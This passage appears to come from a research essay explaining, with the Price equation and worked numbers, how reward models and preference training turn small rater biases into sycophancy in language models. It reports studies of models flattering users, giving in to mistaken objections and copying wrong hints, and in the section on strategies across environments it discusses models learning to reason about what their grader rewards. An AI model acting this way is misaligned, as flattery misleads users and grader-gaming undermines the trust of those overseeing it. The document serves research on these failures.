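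The reward model comes close to meeting the stricter standard that Fuller, Houle and Travis set for animals, because researchers can measure the preference at the start and track how later selection changes it. In their equation, pretraining belongs in the term for selection in another context, and the preference data belongs in the term for selection on the preference itself. The pretraining term dominates when there is little preference data, and the gap begins to narrow as more is added.

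These inherited preferences concern values rather than flattery, and were measured mostly in one-word answers. Base models tend to go along with claims in a prompt, so a reward model built from one could plausibly favour agreement from the start. The seven-point difference between Skywork's two 8B models is compatible with that, but a proper test would measure agreement at the start of reward-model training and track it as training continues, as Christian and colleagues did for love and freedom.

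### Do models from different developers drift the same way?

If judges everywhere share a bias, models from different developers should move in the same direction. The five reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests all favour agreement and confident wording, so most assistants should become more agreeable and express less doubt. Their length biases differ, so a model trained against the DeBERTa judge should become wordier, while one trained against some of the newer judges should become terser.

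Tests of finished assistants fit the prediction about agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them, to varying degrees. In the *Science* paper on users' conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. People endorsed them 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to the news site The Decoder.

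The similarity is weaker on other measures. When Cheng and colleagues gave models both sides of the same moral conflict for *ELEPHANT*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 15% of cases, but Llama 3 8B did so in 68%. Gemini was the clearest exception overall. On posts where the Reddit community had blamed the poster, it offered validation about as often as people did and accepted the poster's framing less often. Yet on ordinary requests for advice it validated users 52 points more than people did. SycEval had ranked Gemini as more sycophantic than GPT-4o, while *ELEPHANT* ranked them the other way round, so a model can be deferential about facts without being especially flattering. (Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may differ.)

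When assistants behave alike, shared training data may be the reason rather than the judges. Developers pretrain on much of the same web text, and some use answers from other companies' assistants in SFT. Preference datasets overlap too. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, and warned that the answers in widely used datasets come largely from the same few model families. Judges that learn from the same data will share biases regardless of human taste.

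A better test would measure the biases of several developers' judges, train a copy of the same starting model against each one, and check whether each copy moved in the direction its judge favoured. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their commercial assistants, but researchers could use open ones. The disagreement over length would make a good first case, because if copies of the same model grew wordier under one judge and terser under another, shared pretraining couldn't explain the difference.

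## How does selection by feedback turn a small bias into a large change?

Raters' measured preferences for agreement and validation are only a few percentage points, but finished assistants validate users far more often than people do. The mathematics of selection shows how training could turn this small preference into a large difference, and why the result depends so much on the starting model.

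### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. In a hypothetical widowbird population, half the males have 40-centimetre tails and half have 60-centimetre tails, so the average is 50. The long-tailed males father 60% of the next generation's sons, and each son inherits his father's tail length exactly. The new average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 centimetres.

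To write this generally, let $z_i$ be the trait of variant $i$ and $q_i$ its share of the population. Its relative reproductive success, $w_i$, is its share after selection divided by its share before. For the long-tailed males this is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and for the short-tailed males it is 0.8. Each variant's new share is $q_i w_i$, so the average trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i \;=\; \mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[z]$$

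The new shares have to add up to one, which means that the average of $w$ is always 1. Multiplying the last term by $\mathbb{E}[w]$ therefore changes nothing, and what results is the definition of a covariance:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[z] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

The average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and zero if there is no such tendency. Among the widowbirds, the longer-tailed group is 10 centimetres above the average in tail length and 0.2 above the average in relative success, and the shorter-tailed group is below both averages by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 10 × 0.2 = 2 centimetres, which is how much the average tail length rose.

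Price's full equation has a second term for differences between offspring and their parents. If every son's tail came out a centimetre shorter than his father's, the average would rise by only one centimetre. Soubki and colleagues derive the same two terms for a language model. The second term is zero for traits visible in the text, but it can be nonzero for traits such as the "sycophancy direction" that Yang and colleagues measured in models' activations, because an update may change how the network represents flattery.

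The covariance can be split further. As Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, points out, it equals a slope multiplied by a variance:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; b \cdot \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here $b$ is how much relative success rises with each extra unit of the trait. For the widowbirds, $b$ is 0.02 per centimetre and the variance is 100, so the product is again 2. In mate choice, $b$ reflects the females' preference, and the variance measures how much the males already differ in the trait. Even a strong preference has no effect if all the males' tails are the same length.

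### The same equation with a reward

In preference training, the slope comes from the reward. The exact solution that DPO relies on multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so an answer's relative success is $e^{\beta r}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. In their first theorem, Shapira and colleagues arrive at

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; \frac{e^{\beta r}}{Z}\right)$$

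which is the Price equation with an exponential weight in place of sons. The behaviour $g$ can be anything measurable, for example 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, it tends to go with a high weight.

The exponential is the main reason a small difference in score has a large effect. When an answer scores one point above its rival, its odds against that rival grow by a factor of about 2.7 if $\beta = 1$ and about 20 if $\beta = 3$.

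Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time that Sydney is Australia's capital, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies them by 2.7 to give 0.68, which is a rate of 40.5%. At $\beta = 3$ the odds become about 5, and the model agrees 83.4% of the time. The rule is simplest in log-odds, where training just adds a constant. If $p$ is the starting rate, $p'$ the rate after training and $\Delta$ the difference in reward, then

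$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} \;=\; \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\Delta$$

Only the product $\beta\Delta$ matters, so a small bias under strong pressure has as much effect as a large bias under weak pressure. A preference that moves raters from 50% to 56% corresponds to about 0.24 points of reward. At $\beta = 1$ it would raise agreement from 20% to only 24%, but at $\beta = 10$ it would raise it to 73%. In the more common notation, which puts the coefficient in front of the KL term, $\beta = 10$ is written as 0.1, a usual choice for DPO.

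The *ELEPHANT* figures allow a similar calculation. Validation appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair vary independently, validation adds about 0.22 points of reward. Moving a model from the human rate of validation (22%) to the assistants' average (72%) requires raising its log-odds by 2.2, which again takes a $\beta$ of about 10. In theory, the judges' slight preference could therefore account for the whole gap.

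Selection by feedback probably doesn't turn a small bias into a large change. In the models that Yang and colleagues followed, most of the increase in flattery came during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little on average. The likely reasons are that real training stops short of the exact solution, that validating answers differ from other answers in many ways that also affect their reward, and that the models already flattered most of the time before preference training began.

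### Why the starting rate matters

The same training has very different effects on rare, occasional and habitual agreement. In each row below, agreement earns one extra point.

| Agreement before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 83.4% |
| 92% | 96.9% | 99.6% |

Agreement that starts at 0.1% grows twentyfold at $\beta = 3$ and still hardly ever appears. The reason is the variance in Frank's version of the equation. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the rate at which agreement grows as pressure increases is

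$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} \;=\; \Delta\, p\,(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 20%, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. When $p$ is 0.1%, the factor is about 0.001, so the same reward has about 1/160 of the effect. The factor peaks at 50% and shrinks above that, which is why the model that already agreed 92% of the time had little room to change. Below 50%, a trait grows faster as it becomes more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a study of how the starting model affects reinforcement learning, refers to "rich-get-richer dynamics".

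Sampling makes rarity matter more than the formula suggests. If a training method draws eight answers per question, a trait found in 0.1% of answers will appear, and so can be favoured, on only about one question in 125. Relying on rarity for protection is still risky, because stronger selection pressure can offset it. Raising a trait from 0.1% to half of all answers takes a $\beta\Delta$ of 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a trait that starts at 20%.

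Shapira and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that a biased reward has almost nothing to amplify if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. Such a model almost never agrees with the user's false belief, so $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. A model that enters preference training with firm answers, in Yao and colleagues' sense, should therefore be harder to push into deference. Firmness offers less protection against flattery, because when a user asks whether an essay is good, there may be no fact to be firm about.

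### Best-of-N selection and rare high scores

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ means stronger selection for answers the reward model scores highly.

If agreeing answers always outscore corrections, the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees. The chance of that is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that any one answer agrees. For a model that agrees 20% of the time, it is 59% with four answers and 97% with sixteen. For a model that agrees 0.1% of the time, it is only 1.6% with sixteen answers.

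Shapira and colleagues prove a general version that looks much like their first theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \;=\; N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does. With $N = 16$, selection makes an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely to reach the user, while an answer at the median almost never does. The weights depend only on rank, so the size of an answer's lead has no effect. In KL-penalised training the size of the lead also matters, and this can reverse the direction of the change.

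Suppose corrections all score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 99% are clumsy and score −0.5, while 1% are highly persuasive and score +3. Training can increase agreement even though the average agreeing answer scores only about −0.47, which a developer who compared averages would not expect. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 20% to 16.7%. At $\beta = 2$, the weight of a persuasive answer is $e^{6}$, or about 403, and agreement rises to 52%. At $\beta = 3$, agreement reaches 95%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are persuasive ones.

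Best-of-N selection takes much longer to turn round on the same scores. With sixteen answers it cuts agreement to about 3%, because persuasive answers are too rare to show up often and corrections beat the clumsy ones. Agreement returns to its starting level only at about 112 answers. (Researchers do sometimes go well beyond that, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 4,096 attempts.)

The example shows how a reward model that prefers correct answers on average can still lead a language model to produce nonsense. The reward model may give low scores to ordinary nonsense but its highest scores to a few very convincing pieces, which strong optimisation finds.

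### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model learns the reward from raters' comparisons of answers. Shapira and colleagues trace a bias in the reward to "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. When both answers correct the user, a rater's choice doesn't show whether the rater prefers correction to agreement.

For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all such pairs:

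$$B \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and data is unlimited, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction exactly when $B$ is positive. Under weak enough pressure, the sign of $B$ then determines whether sycophancy grows.

Because $B$ averages log-odds rather than wins, it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. In log-odds, though, the strong preference against the absurd answers outweighs the mild preference for agreement elsewhere, so $B$ is about −0.09 and the average reward favours correction. A developer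 who counted wins would predict the wrong direction for very weak training. The prediction would be right once $\beta$ passes about 0.1 in this example, because the absurd answers have then lost enough influence for agreement to grow.

Raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the paper also works out how much error the result can tolerate. If the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then the reward gap is at least

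$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the amount to subtract is 0.22. The largest bias that Sharma and colleagues found for any one feature was about 0.24, so the guarantee only just covers it. A reward model could easily learn a smaller bias too.

This kind of bias is a preference for whatever the user believes, so balancing the opinions in the prompts doesn't remove it. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts can still teach a reward model to favour agreement if raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user in both cases.

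Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor answers that agree with the user because they like a supportive tone, or simply because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in hh-rlhf. They leave this as a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

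### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user, either a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, telling the model to endorse the mistake in half and correct it in the other half. On about 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. This share was slightly larger for objections than for suggestions, and similar across reward models with different architectures.

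Next they checked whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a model trained with SFT. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others.

The prediction held, which is unsurprising because the same kind of score both divided the prompts and picked the answers. The test is still informative because the gap came from replies that a different model had been instructed to write. A reward model's leaning on a given question therefore seems to carry over from one model's answers to another's, and developers could measure it before training.

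A version of the model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the SFT version, even though reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The log-odds rule may explain why. Suppose agreement earns an extra point on 35% of prompts and loses a point on the other 65%, and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time on every prompt. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 40.5% on the first group and falls to 8.4% on the second, so the overall rate barely changes, at 19.6%. At $\beta = 3$, the rates are 83.4% and 1.2%, and the overall rate is 30%. Agreement on the second group can't fall below zero, so the increase on the first group eventually outweighs the decrease on the second.

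With still more selection pressure, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of prompts on which agreement is rewarded. A model therefore becomes more sycophantic if it starts below that level and less sycophantic if it starts above it. This may help explain why preference training reduced SycEval scores in two of the three models that Yang and colleagues followed, both of which scored above 50% after SFT. It can't fully explain the results, because OLMo 3 started higher than either of them and its score rose.

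### Strategies that pay in many settings

The Price equation takes each answer's success as given, so it doesn't explain why training favours one trait over another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning into separate training pressures and quantifies each, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward.

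An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests why variety might have this effect. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about the reward or a local skill suited to the task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, much as in the replicator equations of evolutionary biology. Both approaches also improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. Selection between them then stops because neither has an advantage, so the final mix depends heavily on which approach was ahead while the model was still learning.

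In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill because it starts out more effective and the local skill is slow to catch up, or because it improves faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it transfers well between them. If practicing a habit in one environment has a tenth as much effect in each of the others, and 100 environments share the same total training, that habit gets almost 11 times as much effective practice as a skill that doesn't transfer. In the toy model, reward-seeking takes over even when it starts out very rare if there are enough different environments, so a variety of environments can partly make up for a lack of standing variation.

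Flattery could benefit in the same way, though this is an inference from the model. Agreeing with the user takes no knowledge of the subject, whereas learning to correct an essay about Australia helps little with correcting one about tax. If judges slightly favour agreement in every subject, preference training on a thousand subjects might strengthen agreement more than the same number of comparisons on ten subjects. But good habits can generalise too. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic transfers widely without being reward-seeking, and the same is true of checking a user's claim before building on it.

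The toy model makes assumptions that are described as unrealistic in its own text. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task while not thinking about the reward doesn't help with doing the task while thinking about it. It also has to assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, though whether it does is a large part of the question.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later checkpoints from one long reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they had been taught their grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this by comparing OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but didn't find the effect. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so neither tests the prediction directly. But the failed replication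 does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model a reward-seeker.

### Why the equations can't forecast a whole run

Frank describes the Price equation as a notation for dividing up change. It is true of any population, so no experiment could refute it, and it predicts nothing without further information. To use it, one needs to know each variant's relative success, which is known for certain only after the update.

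Shapira and colleagues' theorem fills in the missing information by assuming a fixed reward and an exact solution. Even then, the covariance in the starting model isn't enough to predict the outcome, because training changes the answers used to calculate it. In the example with a few brilliantly persuasive answers, agreeing answers initially score about 0.47 points below corrections on average. By $\beta = 1$, training has removed so many of the clumsy ones that a quarter of the remaining agreeing answers are persuasive, and the average agreeing answer scores 0.38 points above a correction. The gap measured at the start therefore has the wrong sign for most of the run.

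The same thing happens in real training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a judge's traits, such as favouring elephants over tigers, pass to a model through the judge's scores. Over runs of 80 steps, the relationship between trait and reward sometimes appeared from nothing and sometimes reversed. Late in training, its sign matched the trait's overall direction of change in 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs, the rate expected by chance. Measurements on the starting model were more predictive. Across eight judges that differed only in random seed, one such measure correlated with the eventual transfer at 0.65. That is useful for choosing between judges, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

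Forecasts may improve if training has regularities that the equations don't contain. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports one across eight models and seven algorithms. A single dominant direction of change in the parameters accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning, and the model moved along it almost linearly. Extrapolating from an early stretch of training kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Whether flattery also changes almost linearly is unknown, and the reversals in the animal-preference experiments are a reason to doubt it.

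The harder problem is generalisation. The exact solution treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. Suppose the model that agrees 20% of the time is trained on a mixture where agreeing scores one point more than disagreeing on 35% of prompts and one point less on the other 65%. If training adjusts each prompt independently at $\beta = 3$, overall agreement rises to 30%. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt and has to learn one rate for both, the result depends only on the average score difference, which is −0.3, and agreement falls to 9%.

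The rewards, the starting model and the pressure are identical in both cases, so the direction of the change depends entirely on what the network treats as similar. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can yet predict where. Brown and Young (2026) took up this problem because the field has no principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

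## Can training increase flattery when the reward does not favour it?

In the calculations so far, agreeing answers earned a higher or lower reward than corrections. But some rewards don't depend on agreement, such as a reward for getting a sum right. If flattery increases under such a reward, a judge's preference for flattery can't be the reason. The cause may be how the trained model responds to its prompts, or other traits that happen to go along with success.

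Soubki and colleagues describe "trait hitchhiking", in which training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They illustrate it with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

The first demonstration used a toy policy, a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality, and better answers were more likely to earn a reward. Some answers had a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones, even though the rewards were identical in both cases. This follows from the Price equation, in which only the covariance between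 trait and success matters.

### A model that learned to copy hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained a real model, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on sums such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four answer options. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Some runs had no hints. In the others, a hint such as "Another person suggested D" appeared above each question, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

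The test used 512 new questions with only wrong hints. For each question, the researchers compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option and when it named a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 on this measure, and one that always copies them scores 1. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. After training with less reliable hints or none, changing the hint had almost no effect on the model's choices.

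A simple calculation explains where the results divide. The model could write at most 16 tokens, too few to work through the sum. If it could only guess, copying a hint that is right with probability $p$ would earn $p$ on average, and picking one of the other three options at random would earn $(1-p)/3$.

| Hints that are right in training | Average reward for copying | Average reward for picking another option | Follows wrong hints afterwards? |
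|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hardly |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Hardly |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Almost always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Almost always |

The two strategies do equally well at 25%, where a hint carries no information. This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the toy policy, because copying was how the model got answers right and did not just accompany success. The reward function did not include agreement, but agreeing still earned more reward.

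At 10%, the model would have gained by avoiding whatever the hint named, but it didn't clearly learn to. This may be because it already tended to follow suggestions but not to avoid them. Alternatively, 100 updates may have been too few for the weaker incentive to have an effect.

The copying resembles a sensory trap, like the female water mite's response to a trembling male. The model learned to copy hints because they were usually right in training, so it also copies a user who is mistaken.

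The resemblance doesn't extend to how the response arose. Female mites hunted by vibration before males trembled, whereas in the experiment training itself strengthened the response until it was almost automatic. The experiment is therefore closer to the earlier part of the mites' history, when selection on feeding built the response that males later exploited. It also has no signaller that gains from a wrong hint, since the hints were written by the researchers and didn't evolve.

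The same incentive could exist in ordinary training with a perfectly accurate grader. If users' suggestions are right more often than the model's own guesses, the model gets more reward by deferring on questions it can't work out, but not on those it can. On this account, deference should grow most on questions too hard for the model, but Soubki and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty.

The Price equation's estimates for each update added up to within 0.033 of the actual change in copying on the 0-to-1 scale. This close fit confirms that the equation accounted for the change, but does not show that it could have forecast it.

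### Traits inside the network

Hitchhiking also affects a model's internal activity. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network had learned to detect. Before training, five features were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five were unrelated to correctness. During training, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, mostly within the first five updates, while the third changed little. Across the first two groups, the Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

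In that experiment the researchers froze the part of the network that produces the features, so a given answer always had the same feature values. When they let training change the whole network, one feature was more active in the answers that training favoured, which should have raised its average. But training also made the feature less active for the same answers, and its average fell in all three runs.

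A falling reading on an internal measure of sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that training has stopped favouring sycophantic answers. (The researchers didn't work out what their 15 features represent, so it's unknown whether any of them relate to flattery.)

### Flattery from neutral-looking answers

Training can also make a model capitulate more often even when the data contains no examples of capitulation. Camila Blank and colleagues report this effect in OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the correct answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately". The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, and the DPO model did so 31.6% of the time.

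Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. The larger model also gives in to objections more often, 13.6% of the time compared with 0.6%. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT models on pairs written by different models to see whether that difference carried over to the retrained models.

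| Starting model | Writer of preferred answers | Writer of rejected answers | Gives in to objections after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B SFT (12.5% before DPO) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| | OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 11.9% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 17.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT (11.4% before DPO) | Many models, chosen by a GPT judge | Many models, chosen by a GPT judge | 7.0% |
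| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0% |

In the OLMo-2 rows, the smaller model gives in more often than the larger one, 46.4% of the time compared with 27.1%. Training the student to prefer the smaller model's answers made it give in more, so the effect doesn't simply come from imitating a larger model. Reversing the Qwen labels almost eliminated capitulation, but accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many replies were cut off before they gave an answer.

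The algebra of DPO suggests why this happens. If one model $C$ writes every preferred answer and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

which is high for anything $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. Applied to giving in, the rates of 13.6% and 0.6% make this about 3.1 points. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log-ratio of their capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student learns from the difference between the writers, so it can overshoot the writer it learns to prefer, as OLMo 3 did with Qwen3-32B.

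Reading the preference pairs would not have revealed this reward. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. An AI judge found that answers endorsing the user's position were about equally rare among preferred and rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues would suggest checking the labels for a bias towards agreement. A developer who did so would have expected training to reduce such agreement.

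However, that check covered claims already in the prompt, while the test measured how the model responded to objections to its answer. Training can make a model give in more often even when there is a preference against deferring.

The increase also depended on the type of objection. When the user named a wrong alternative, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate after DPO was 96.7%. This helps explain why Yang and colleagues found only a small increase in the same model at the same stage, since every rebuttal in their SycEval tests named a wrong answer.

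Hidden signals of this kind can affect different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches an ordinary preference dataset for pairs in which an instruction to be sycophantic would make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The selected pairs appear unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them with DPO made all five models tested more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. When Blank and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, it worked little better than choosing pairs at random. They think the signal there is spread too thinly across the data.

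### Random rewards and a habit of writing code

A random reward carries no information about which answers are better, so any consistent change must come from the model or the training method. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with rewards that ranged from sensible to absurd.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, a mathematics test (points) |
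|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse under the spurious rewards, though correct rewards helped OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked up in pretraining. The model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

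At those accuracies, the change of style alone would add about 10 points, roughly half the gain. A separate test also suggests that the style itself helps. When the researchers made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, though the same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. A habit can also be common without being useful. The SFT version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse on those than on the rest.

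Random rewards resemble genetic drift, in which a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. A habit that starts at 65% would take over in about 65% of runs and disappear in the rest, so the average across runs would not change. A consistent rise requires something that favours the common habit.

Shao and colleagues propose that the cause is clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. When they trained without clipping, accuracy varied widely between runs and could rise or fall by chance.

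Two groups dispute this explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, it never did so. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards steadily improved performance but random rewards did not reliably improve it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

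*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. When the team trained the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the learning signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. Performance often improved when they switched clipping off. They also found gains in a stronger Llama model, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

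Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. They calculate that if $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is $n(G-n)/G$. But this equals the signal that perfect rewards would have provided, so on average the correct answers receive no net reinforcement. The formula may explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

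Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the best evidence that the starting model matters. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from after a little "mid-training" on more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

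The test used newly generated arithmetic, so memorised answers can't explain all of the improvement, but the gains were erratic. In another experiment, the later checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs did extremely well. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the cause unresolved but finds agreement that a strong existing tendency in the model can outweigh the effect expected from the reward alone.

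### Starting model or reward?

A common habit can also spread without random rewards. Geodesic examined a toy model with two equally rewarded behaviours and a worse third one. At each step, a behaviour's parameter changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The two better behaviours have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead keeps growing.

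Suppose a model gives warm, correct answers 30% of the time, plain, correct answers 20% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The reward depends only on correctness. The exact solution behind DPO would preserve the 3-to-2 ratio of warm to plain answers, giving about 59% and 40% once wrong answers had fallen to 1%. Under Geodesic's updates, warm answers rise to about 82% and plain ones fall to 17%. The warm style was only slightly more common at the start, but it becomes the model's usual style even though the reward doesn't favour it.

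Real training uses samples, so chance can reverse the outcome, particularly when the two styles start close together. It is still unknown whether large models behave this way, and Geodesic presents the result as an aid to intuition rather than as proof.

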